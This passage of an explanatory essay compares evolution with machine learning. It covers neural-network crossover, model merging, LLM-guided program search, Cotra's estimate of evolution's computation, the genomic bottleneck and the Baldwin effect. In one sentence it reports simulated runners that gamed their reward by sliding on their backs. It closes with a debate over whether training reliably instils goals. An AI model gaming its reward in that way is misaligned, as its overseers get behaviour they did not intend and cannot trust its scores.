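| Plain panel, standard mutation | about e·n·ln n | about half as many |
| Plain panel, best known design | at least about n·ln n | proportional to n |
| Panel with a valley k switches wide | about nᵏ | at most about nᵏ⁻¹ log n |
| Jansen and Wegener's "real royal road" | exponential in n | polynomial in n |

The last row has the most dramatic result, but Jansen and Wegener built that problem specifically to show that crossover can be essential. Prügel-Bennett (2004), in *When A Genetic Algorithm Outperforms Hill-Climbing*, also uses a toy problem, a steady slope interrupted by hurdles. These results refute the idea that crossover is useless in software, but an engineer can't use them to tell whether a new problem has the right structure. On the plain panel, testing each switch in turn still beats all of these methods.

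### Crossing neural networks

Crossing two separately trained neural networks usually produces a bad one. Suppose each network has two hidden units, one detecting vertical edges and one detecting horizontal edges, but the two networks have them in opposite orders. A child that takes its first unit from one parent and its second from the other may get two vertical detectors and no horizontal one. Averaging the weights is no better, because each unit becomes a mixture of the two detectors.

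The order of the units in a layer doesn't affect what a network computes, so two training runs needn't arrive at the same order. A layer of 1,000 units has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ equivalent orders. Two finches, by contrast, inherited the layout of their chromosomes from a common ancestor, so the gene at a given position does the same job in both.

One remedy is to reorder the units of one network to match the other's. In 2022, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues used their method for this, Git Re-Basin, to average some separately trained image classifiers with almost no loss of accuracy. The method worked best for wide networks.

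The simpler remedy is to combine models that share an ancestor. When engineers fine-tune copies of one pretrained model separately, the units usually keep the same roles in every copy, because fine-tuning changes the weights only a little. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2022 that averaging the weights of several such copies, which they called a "model soup", often gave a more accurate classifier than the best single copy. The averaged model takes no more computation to run than one copy.

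*Evolutionary model merging* automates the choice of what to combine. In a paper published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI merged a Japanese language model with two English models specialised in mathematics. They used an evolution strategy, a method that normally has no crossover, to set how much of each parent to use in each part of the network. On maths problems in Japanese, the parents scored 10%, 18% and 30%, and the merged model scored 52%.

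That is a large gain for a search that never computed a gradient, but gradient descent had already trained all three parents. The search only had to set a modest number of mixing proportions rather than seven billion weights. A 2025 method called MERGE³ cut the computation needed to score the candidates by a factor of about 50, mainly by testing each one on a small, carefully chosen set of questions.

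M2N2, another Sakana AI project from 2025, resembles biological evolution more closely. It evolves the points at which to cut and join two models, makes models compete for credit on each training example so that specialists survive, and pairs parents that are good at different things. This pairing addresses the loss of variety that ruined the royal road test. M2N2 also evolved classifiers of handwritten digits from random starting networks, though classifying digits is very easy by current standards.

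### Language models that propose the changes

Engineers can also apply evolutionary search to programs and let a language model write the variations. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, keeps a database of programs and their scores. It gives a language model some of the better programs and prompts it to write an improved one. It then scores the new program with an automatic test and keeps it if it is good or usefully different. Because the prompt contains several earlier programs, the model can combine their ideas as well as alter one of them.

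AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes when applied recursively. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

DeepMind also tested which parts of the system were necessary. Results got worse when the model always started from the original program instead of from evolved ones, and when a smaller language model wrote the changes. So the results depended on both selection and the quality of the mutations.

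The bias in natural mutations comes from the chemistry of DNA and has little to do with what the organism needs. *Sex as an Algorithm* notes, for example, that nearly a quarter of single-base mutations in humans happen at a C that comes before a G. In contrast, a language model has learned, through gradient descent on a vast number of working programs, which changes tend to make sense. It rarely proposes one that breaks the syntax, and it can rename a variable everywhere at once, which a series of independent random changes would almost never do.

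A search needs fewer evaluations when its proposals are better. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, from September 2025, improved slightly on AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 26 circles in a square after testing only about 150 programs. It explicitly includes crossover by prompting a language model to combine two programs.

A language model can also get more information from each test than a score. GEPA, a 2025 method that evolves the written instructions given to a model, has a language model read the record of each attempt, including any error messages, and suggest what went wrong. It did better on average than GRPO over several tasks while using up to 35 times fewer attempts. This verbal form of credit assignment is much less exact than backpropagation, but it works on steps that have no gradient, such as a call to a search engine.

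In all these systems, the language model's weights stay fixed while the programs or instructions evolve. TTT-Discover, which researchers at Stanford, Nvidia and elsewhere released in January 2026, also trains the model during the search. After each round, reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of proposal more likely. TTT-Discover improved on AlphaEvolve's bound for a problem about overlapping sets of numbers that Paul Erdős posed in the 1950s, using an openly available model and a few hundred dollars of computing.

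## How much computation evolution used, and what the environment supplied

An evolutionary search that starts with a trained language model can succeed after a few hundred tests, but natural selection had no such starting point. The best-known estimate of the computation natural selection used is still 10⁴¹ FLOP, the evolutionary anchor in Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra wanted to predict when engineers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

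### Cotra's estimate

Cotra multiplies the time since the first nervous systems by the total rate at which all nervous systems compute. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the first neurons to the origin of animals, about 600 million years ago. That is 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounds to 10¹⁶.

Cotra uses nematodes, tiny worms with a population of about 10²¹, to estimate the rate of computation. The best-studied species has around 7,500 synapses, and she assumes that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP per second. Together the worms perform 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds.

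Human brains add little to the total because there were no people for almost all of those 600 million years. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second together, nearly as much as the worms.

The length of time is uncertain by a factor of two or three, and the number of nematodes by a factor of ten either way. The computation per neuron is much more uncertain. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure works out to about 33 FLOP per second for each one. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates that a very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million, and more detailed models take 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. With Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, Cotra's method would give about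 4 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP. The relevant model is the one that needs the least computation while still letting selection find the same abilities, and nobody knows which model that is.

Cotra also leaves out the cells that came before true neurons, and the cost of simulating DNA, which might exceed the cost of simulating neurons in very simple animals. But engineers could use smaller populations and less noisy measures of fitness. She assumes these considerations offset one another and admits that this is a fudge.

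Most of the worms in the total were not our ancestors. The human and nematode lines separated at least 560 million years ago, and Cotra uses modern nematodes only as a stand-in for our small ancestors. But 10²¹ is the population of an entire phylum, and no single breeding population was probably ever that large. The total is therefore too high unless the other branches were failed attempts at the same search, any of which might have led to human-level intelligence.

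### Counting neurons and sunlight

Shulman and Bostrom assumed that each of 10¹⁹ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. To simulate a billion years of these neurons' activity in one year, a computer would need to perform 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, or between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP over the whole year.

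The lower figure looks like a mistake. Their least demanding neuron model uses about 1 FLOP per second per neuron, which gives a total of 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. With that correction, Cotra's estimate would fall slightly below their range instead of inside it.

Evolution's computation can also be estimated from energy. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and Earth absorbs about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year. The forecaster Ege Erdil combined the two, made large deductions because real organisms are nowhere near this limit, and estimated 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

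Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a two-month project, replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of the human body. They reasoned that a joule of sunlight surely produces less computation, on average, than a joule of human food. This gave an upper bound of 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, about a sixth of Cotra's estimate, and a best guess of 1.79 × 10³⁷ FLOP.

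However, the method they describe seems to give a much larger number. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so if its brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that is about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10³³ joules, which would give 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. Erdil assumed only a hundredth to a thousandth of Earth's energy went into evolution, but even a thousandth would give 4 × 10⁴³ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt's best guess is roughly what five months of sunlight would give, so their calculation may have left out the number of years. Unless there is another explanation, 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ isn't a safe upper bound.

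| Method | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Nematode-like animals | 10⁴¹ |
| All neurons, with simple to very detailed models | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ as published |
| Sunlight, with deductions from the physical limit | 10⁴⁵ |
| Sunlight, at the human body's efficiency | at most 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ as published |

### The gap between evolution and today's training runs

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ calculations to train, according to *New York Times* figures that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*. GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ in 2018, so the number rose about 50-million-fold in eight years. The research group Epoch AI had earlier listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known.

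Cotra's total is therefore roughly 10^14 times the largest published figures. On her numbers, the world's nervous systems would perform all the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra in under two minutes.

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the gap would close in 20 years. But much of the growth has come from higher spending, which can't keep rising so fast for that long.

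### Counting lives

The computer scientist Eric Baum, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, estimated very roughly that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. The upper figure is plausible if we count single cells. About 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and other prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus) are alive today. If that many had divided once a year for 3.5 billion years, they would have produced about 2 × 10⁴⁰ cells.

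Far fewer creatures had neurons. If each nematode-like animal lived for about a month, Cotra's population adds up to 7 × 10³⁰ lives over 600 million years. Each life, counted as one evaluation, would take about 26 billion FLOP, which is what a language model with a billion parameters uses to process 13 tokens.

The human line has used far less computation since it split from the chimpanzee line. Before farming, fewer than ten million people were alive at any one time, so roughly 230,000 generations contained at most 2.3 × 10¹² lives. Even if all of these people had had modern brains, their brains would have performed only about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. If the abilities that engineers find hardest to reproduce appeared in this period, then this is the relevant total, and it is about 50,000 times smaller than Cotra's. But engineers would first need something equivalent to an ape's brain.

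| Part of the search | Lives | Generations in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| All life, including single cells | 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ | about 10¹² |
| Nematode-like animals | about 7 × 10³⁰ | about 7 × 10⁹ |
| Human line since the split from chimpanzees | at most 2.3 × 10¹² | about 230,000 |

At one generation per second, a computer would take over 200 years to simulate seven billion generations in sequence, however many chips it had.

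### A world that evolution didn't have to compute

All these organisms lived in the real world, so testing them took no computation. Physics determined whether a worm dried out or found food. Its predators, parasites and competitors were evolving too, so the tests kept changing without anyone designing new ones.

Cotra's total includes the rivals' neurons but not their bodies, the plants and microbes, or the physical surroundings. Sempere objected to this omission but wasn't sure how detailed the simulated world would have to be. The computer game Minecraft needs hardware capable of roughly 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, while a £1.2 billion supercomputer built solely to simulate the atmosphere performs 6 × 10¹⁶.

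Ahuja and Schmidt estimated that running Minecraft or an older atmospheric simulation for a billion years would take between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Adding either to 10⁴¹ FLOP would barely change the total. But a computer running Minecraft simulates a world for one player, not for 10²¹ worms, and an atmospheric model has no soil or leaves for an animal to live in. A blogger called Meandering Moose proposed simulating every molecule instead, and estimated that this would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Even that assumes only one operation per atom per second, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is far too few.

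A commenter on Sempere's essay estimated how much computation a rerun of evolution could use to simulate the environment without noticeably changing Cotra's total. If the neurons take 10²⁵ FLOP per second, another 4 × 10²⁴ for the environment is well within the margin of error. Divided over Earth's surface, that gives each 10-metre by 10-metre square roughly 10¹² FLOP per second, similar to a high-end graphics card. The commenter thought this would probably be enough for very detailed physics.

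The original budget would give each worm only about 4,000 FLOP per second, which is too little if every worm needs detailed surroundings of its own. Giving each worm 10¹¹ FLOP per second would raise the total to 10⁴⁸ FLOP. The commenter doubted that the worms mattered that much and preferred to allot a graphics card's worth of computation to each human-sized animal, which the original budget easily covers.

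Sempere wasn't convinced that one could divide the world into squares so neatly, since things move between them. He also worried that the world might become inconsistent if empty areas were simulated in less detail, as the commenter had suggested. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that Cotra's forecast assumes the computation needed will fall as learning algorithms improve, but better learning algorithms don't reduce the computation needed to simulate rivers or weather. If the environment takes as much computation as the neurons today, it could therefore account for most of the computation later.

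The commenter replied that the evolutionary estimate barely affects most forecasts. Shah agreed, but pointed out that Sempere had been criticising its use as an upper bound. The commenter accepted that the environment could conceivably add six orders of magnitude, and that anyone who relied heavily on the estimate should account for this.

Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment could be better for evolving intelligence than a natural one if it rewarded abstract reasoning instead of, say, fast reflexes. They also consider testing robots in the real world, which would avoid the computation needed for simulation. But robots can't run faster than real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

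### What games and text supply

Current AI systems learn in environments that take much less computation to run. Elsewhere in her report, Cotra says that running a game-playing model takes roughly as much computation as running the game, and that the model can play against copies of itself. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes of experience. A model that writes software can run its programs on an ordinary computer, which is a real environment rather than a simulated one.

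Supplying text takes even less computation, because the program only has to read it. Cotra estimated that GPT-3's training text amounted to about 100 lifetimes of reading, and later models were trained on far more. But text doesn't respond to a model's actions. A model can process a description of a chemistry experiment, but it can't raise the temperature in that experiment and observe the result. Recording every possible action and its result in advance would take an impractical amount of data, so developers also use games, programming tasks and other settings that respond to what the model does.

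People, who are a product of natural selection, wrote most of this text. A language model can therefore learn about objects, plans and other minds from creatures that already understood them. Natural selection started without such a source, so the gap of 14 orders of magnitude doesn't measure how much better gradient descent is than selection.

### Would intelligence evolve again?

Shulman and Bostrom raise a more basic problem with all these totals, an *observer selection effect*. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had succeeded there, because otherwise they wouldn't exist to ask. If Earth was that lucky, almost every rerun of its history would fail, and the computation used on Earth would be far too little to produce human-level intelligence reliably.

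How much we can learn from our own existence depends on which side of a philosophical dispute is right. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people are created, in rooms 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, 1,000 people are created, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so if you learn that you are in one of those rooms, you should be about 99% sure of heads. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence for outcomes with more people. Tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and learning that it is one of the first ten makes them equally likely.

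The self-indication assumption counts strongly against the view that intelligence is extremely rare, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily has far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology almost without looking at the evidence. The assumption also implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

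With the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence doesn't show whether intelligence is rare, so we need evidence that the selection effect didn't guarantee. The best example is *convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages develop similar abilities, as octopuses, crows and elephants did. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food.

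Any observers would find that intelligence had evolved among their own ancestors, however unlikely that was, but they wouldn't necessarily find intelligent octopuses as well. Getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's therefore probably doesn't take astronomical luck.

Slides by Shulman list the remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, or the step from a chimpanzee's or crow's intelligence to ours may be very hard. The common ancestor of these animals may also have happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Convergent evolution doesn't rule this out, because they all inherited their neurons from that ancestor. Similarly, eyes evolved many times, but always using light-sensitive proteins already present in a shared ancestor.

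The lack of a second human-level species is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from doing the same, and all other hominins are extinct.

Timing provides a separate test. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson studied *hard steps*, evolutionary steps that would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. Hanson compares them to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour. Most people fail, but those who succeed spend about the same time on each hard lock on average, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years. Likewise, when all the hard steps happen in time, the habitable time left after the last one is on average about as long as the time between steps.

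Earth will probably be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, of which 1.1 billion, or 20%, remain. If there were seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets that completed them all would have done so this early, which suggests that there weren't many more than seven. The six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees are very unlikely to contain more than one hard step.

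Erdil used Hanson's work to estimate how much allowing for luck could add to the computation, and Ahuja and Schmidt report a figure of at most about six orders of magnitude. The model assumes that one planet in 10²⁰ produces a civilisation that expands into space. The chance of completing n hard steps grows with the nth power of the time available. Success on a single planet would therefore become likely with about 2,200 times as much time if there are six hard steps, or about five million times as much if there are three. Both factors are far smaller than 10²⁰ because evolution can build on completed steps when it has more time on one planet, but must start again on each new planet.

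Erdil added that there might be no need to correct for luck if the abilities that matter evolved in the last ten million years. These results depend heavily on Hanson's model, including the guess about how rare civilisations are.

### When the total is an upper bound

If engineers could repeat evolution's search with the same amount of computation and expect the same result, 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough. They could do this only if the environment took little enough computation to simulate, evolution's success didn't depend on great luck, and they had a suitable set of designs to search. *Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* argues that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that a program could search efficiently and that includes one capable of general intelligence. Training usually adjusts only the weights of a fixed network, and if no setting of those weights produces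 general intelligence, even 10⁴¹ FLOP of training will fail.

Cotra thought it very likely that training a transformative model with 2020 methods would take no more computation than she estimated evolution had used. She gave about a 10% chance that it would take more than any of her biological comparisons predicted.

If the conditions hold, engineers will probably need much less than the total. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of its selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. It also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and it had no gradients. Engineers also don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. Shulman and Bostrom say we don't know whether the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 25 would reduce even the top of their range to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than GPT-6 Astra's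 training used.

With uncertainty this large, the evolutionary total is a poor basis for dating advanced AI. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander looks back at Cotra's forecast, which centred on the 2050s, and blames its lateness mainly on algorithmic progress. Algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year, whereas Cotra had expected an improvement of about 30%. Alexander adds that removing the highest and lowest biological comparisons would barely change the forecast. (He gives the evolutionary one as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which is Erdil's figure and not Cotra's.)

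If a training run corresponds to one person's learning, as Byrnes argues, it should be compared with far less computation than evolution used. Cotra estimates that one person's learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP over 32 years, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-6 Astra's training used.

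## Which part of machine learning evolution corresponds to

We can compare a training run with all of evolution or with one person's learning. The choice affects both the estimate of computation and what we can learn from human evolution about the minds that training produces. The right choice depends largely on how much of an adult brain the genome determines.

### Three pairings

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared pretraining to evolution in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built that ability in. Pretraining likewise gives a model a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work. Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning the version that is practical with today's technology.

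Patel objected that a model's weights are effectively its whole brain, whereas a sperm and an egg contain no brain. The brain has to grow, and DNA can't hold a setting for every synapse. Evolution therefore seems closer to finding the learning algorithm that the brain runs during a lifetime. Byrnes and Pope defend this pairing, with a lifetime as the training run.

Karpathy mostly agreed, but replied that pretraining does two separate things. The model picks up facts, and it also develops general procedures, including the ability to learn from examples in its input. Developing these procedures is the part that resembles evolution. Karpathy suspects that the facts hold models back and would like to remove many of them.

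In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador matches training to both evolution and lifetime learning. A network usually starts with random weights, so training has to supply both what an animal inherits and what it learns. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this as "supervised learning". One commenter who answered CuriousApe11 also paired culture with the process that generates the training data.

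### What fits in a genome

The human genome has three billion bases at two bits each, so it holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. Hledík and colleagues think the actual information content is far lower, because much of the sequence is to some degree random. In 2023 the Zoonomia project compared 240 mammal species and found that selection had detectably preserved about 11% of the human genome. That would leave about 80 megabytes to specify the whole body, though the figure is rough because weak selection can spread a single bit over many bases.

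Zador assumes that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in total. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of all the connections, without their strengths, would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome can hold only one bit for every 17,000 synapses, so the list would be about 600,000 times too large to fit.

A nematode's genome is large enough to specify the wiring of its nervous system. A complete table of the connections among its 302 neurons would take about 91,000 bits, and the genome can hold about 200 million. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

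The weights of a large language model are more like the list of synapses than like the genome. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, nearly 190 times the most the genome can hold. The code for a learning algorithm can be much smaller. Karpathy's teaching program nanoGPT defines and trains a small language model in about 600 lines, not counting the software libraries it uses.

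These numbers are strong evidence against pairing the genome with a trained model's weights, but they don't show that a newborn's brain is blank, because a short rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can lay out a network of any size. The important question is whether short rules can also produce useful networks.

### Growing a network from a small genome

Zador uses the term *genomic bottleneck* for the limit on what one generation can pass to the next. He suspects this limit is partly an advantage, because a small genome favours wiring rules that work in many situations. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex, for example, have quite similar wiring. One species of lungfish has a genome over 40 times the size of ours, so ours could probably have been much larger.

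In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on artificial networks. They gave every neuron a short binary label. A second, much smaller network took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. The small network corresponded to the genome, and running it on every pair of neurons corresponded to development.

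To find a good "genome", they trained the large network briefly on its task, adjusted the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, and used it to generate a new large network. They repeated this cycle 500 times for handwritten digits. They then tested how well a newly generated network performed before it had any training of its own.

| Task | Compression | Score at "birth" | Score of an ordinary network after training |
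|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small photos in ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3,500 times | nearly the full score | – |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | 4.9 times | nearly the full score | – |

The smallest genome for digits had 613 parameters, compared with 636,010 in the network it generated. A network with random weights classifies about 10% of the digits and photos correctly, which is no better than chance. When Shuvaev and colleagues kept the generated weights but shuffled their positions, the network also scored no better than chance, so the pattern of connections was essential.

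The results were mixed when a network had to learn a new task. A genome for digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothes. A genome for photos helped a network learn to read house numbers, and worked as well as copying all the original weights, despite having 92 times fewer parameters. When only the first layer came from the photo task, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data with the genome, compared with 4.8 with copied weights.

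The simulated runner provided the best evidence that compression can be useful in itself. Ordinary training often produced runners that tumbled on their heads or slid along on their backs, which earned about as much reward as running. Runners grown from a compressed genome ran normally. When the experimenters raised gravity by 50%, these runners also adapted much faster than runners with copied weights.

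Zador argues that inherited structure lets animals learn quickly. In the photo experiment, however, the generated networks started at a higher score but then improved along the same curve as an ordinary network, so they didn't learn any faster.

It is also hard to say how much this reveals about brains. The compression a human brain needs is hundreds of times greater than the largest in the table. The smallest possible genome in this scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks might compress much further. But some of the compression probably reflects networks that were larger than their tasks required. Shuvaev and colleagues also trained both networks by gradient descent, and the genome copied weights that the large network had learned, which real genes can't do. So the experiments show that small genomes for useful networks exist, but not whether natural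 selection could find them.

*Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work from 2022 that is more directly relevant to selection. Christoph Stöckl, Dominik Lang and Wolfgang Maass used evolution strategies, which need no gradients, to set the probabilities of connections between types of neuron. The resulting networks could do simple computations and control movement without learning.

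*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to networks with memory. The network read a stream of ones and zeros and had to work out, for example, whether the last 40 digits contained an odd number of ones. It grew by adding copies of one module, so only the connections between modules differed. With 80 neurons per module, each new module needs 6,400 such connections, and a network that can handle 40 digits needs about 243,000. A generator with three layers of 16 neurons produced all of them, and its size stayed almost constant as the task got harder. When modules had fewer than 60 neurons, the generated connections also tolerated random damage better than directly trained ones. Training again used backpropagation.

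### Behaviour that doesn't wait for learning

Zador thinks most animal behaviour is innate. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. *Complex computation from developmental priors* notes that newly hatched turtles head for the sea and mice respond to a looming shape overhead. The length and layout of a deer mouse's burrow depend on its species, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still build burrows like those of their biological parents.

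Selection should favour abilities that are present at birth. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth and a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive the month. Learning is worthwhile when the environment changes too quickly for evolution to keep up. For example, an animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

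Byrnes opposes psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who argues that people have an evolved instinct for language, and Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who describe the mind as a collection of specialised programs that evolved to solve particular problems our ancestors faced. If they are right, evolution supplied much of what a training run supplies to a model, and Byrnes's pairing leaves out something important.

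The size of the genome doesn't rule this out. At four bytes per parameter, the genome that scored 94% on digits is about 8 kilobytes. Yudkowsky estimates 7.5 megabytes for the brain's wiring, which would be enough for over 900 programs of that size. Many evolved programs are surely more complicated than reading digits, but changes in a few parts of the genome may be enough to alter one. In 2013 Jesse Weber and colleagues traced much of the difference in burrows between two species of deer mouse to four regions of the genome.

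Often the genome seems to supply a framework that experience fills in. Some cells in a rat's brain are active only when the rat is in a particular place, and together they form a map. Pups form such a map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability is innate, but they have to learn each map. Human babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and later learn who each face belongs to.

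The best pairing may therefore differ between species. Evolution produced nearly all of a spider's abilities, whereas humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, and nobody inherits the ability to read. Language is harder to assign to evolution or learning. Language models learn grammar without any built-in structure specific to language, which shows that such structure isn't strictly necessary. But they are trained on far more words than any child hears, so children may still need it.

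### How learning can guide evolution

Learning can also affect which genes spread, even though animals don't pass on what they learn. James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed this in 1896, and biologists now call it the *Baldwin effect*. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated it with a simulation, and *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) summarises the details.

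Each of 1,000 organisms has 20 genes, one for each possible connection in a small brain. A gene can make the connection, omit it, or leave the choice to learning. The brain is useful only if all 20 connections are right, and having 19 right is no better than having none. Without learning, selection therefore has no gradual improvements to favour, and only one of the 2²⁰ (just over a million) possible brains works.

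An organism with undecided connections tries random settings for them, up to 1,000 times in its life. If it hits on the right combination, it keeps it. An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, one that is born with the right brain has a fitness of 20, and one that learns has a fitness of

1 + 19n/1,000,

where n is the number of trials it has left when it succeeds. The following figures are for organisms whose genes contain no mistakes.

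| Connections left to learning | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 13 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | no learning needed | 20 |

Learning turns a single spike in fitness into a slope, because an organism born with half its connections correct usually finds the rest in time, and so leaves more offspring than one born with fewer correct.

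At the start, half of all gene copies left their connection to be set by learning, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. About three organisms in 1,000 had no wrong genes. A typical one of these had 13 undecided connections and a one in nine chance of success. Once some organisms succeeded, their genes spread quickly, and the wrong versions disappeared within about 20 generations. The same simulation without learning never solved the problem. Even if an organism had been born with the right brain by chance, mating would probably have broken up its combination of genes.

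Twenty generations contain only 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million possible brains. However, those organisms can make up to 20 million learning trials in total, so the method reduces the number of organisms needed but not the number of guesses. This is still a large advantage in nature, because trying out a behaviour takes much less time and energy than raising an animal.

Evolution doesn't set every connection. According to Houghton, about 55% of the gene copies end up right, and the other 45% still leave the connection to learning. Hinton and Nowlan explain that there is little selection pressure to fix the last few connections, because learning finds them so quickly. This can't be the whole explanation, since 45% of 20 is nine connections, and going from nine to eight would raise average fitness by about 30%. Inman Harvey argued in 1993 that chance also plays a part. The first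 successful families take over so fast that the right version of some genes is lost, and the simulation has no mutation to bring it back.

The simulation is deliberately extreme. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* points out that the simulated organisms search at random, which barely counts as learning. Better learning methods would strengthen the Baldwin effect when some wrong settings are closer to the answer than others. The organisms also have to recognise success when they find it, so that ability must evolve first. Hinton and Nowlan add that biologists who think natural fitness landscapes already have gentle slopes have little reason to care about the effect.

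Cooperation can also create a slope. Houghton used it in place of learning, putting 1,024 organisms into groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the right version. The average number of right genes soon rose from six to about 16.

The Baldwin effect complicates any pairing that assigns some abilities to evolution and others to learning, because a behaviour that every generation of an animal's ancestors had to learn can gradually become innate.

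### What the pairing means for arguments about AI goals

When Yudkowsky and Soares use contraception as evidence that training towards a goal won't reliably instil it, they treat evolution as the training process and a person as the trained model.

Pope instead compares a training run to a lifetime. On this view, each modern person is a new training run, not a trained system that began to behave differently in a new environment. Modern people have different experiences from hunter-gatherers, so we should expect them to behave differently. He concludes that human evolution is no evidence about how trained AI systems will behave in new situations. He also compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Those explosions give no reason to expect other companies' cars to explode.

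The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that explaining one event in human history doesn't make evolution worthless as evidence, because by that standard we would have to reject most historical comparisons. This seems right, but evidence from a process with such a different structure should still count for less.

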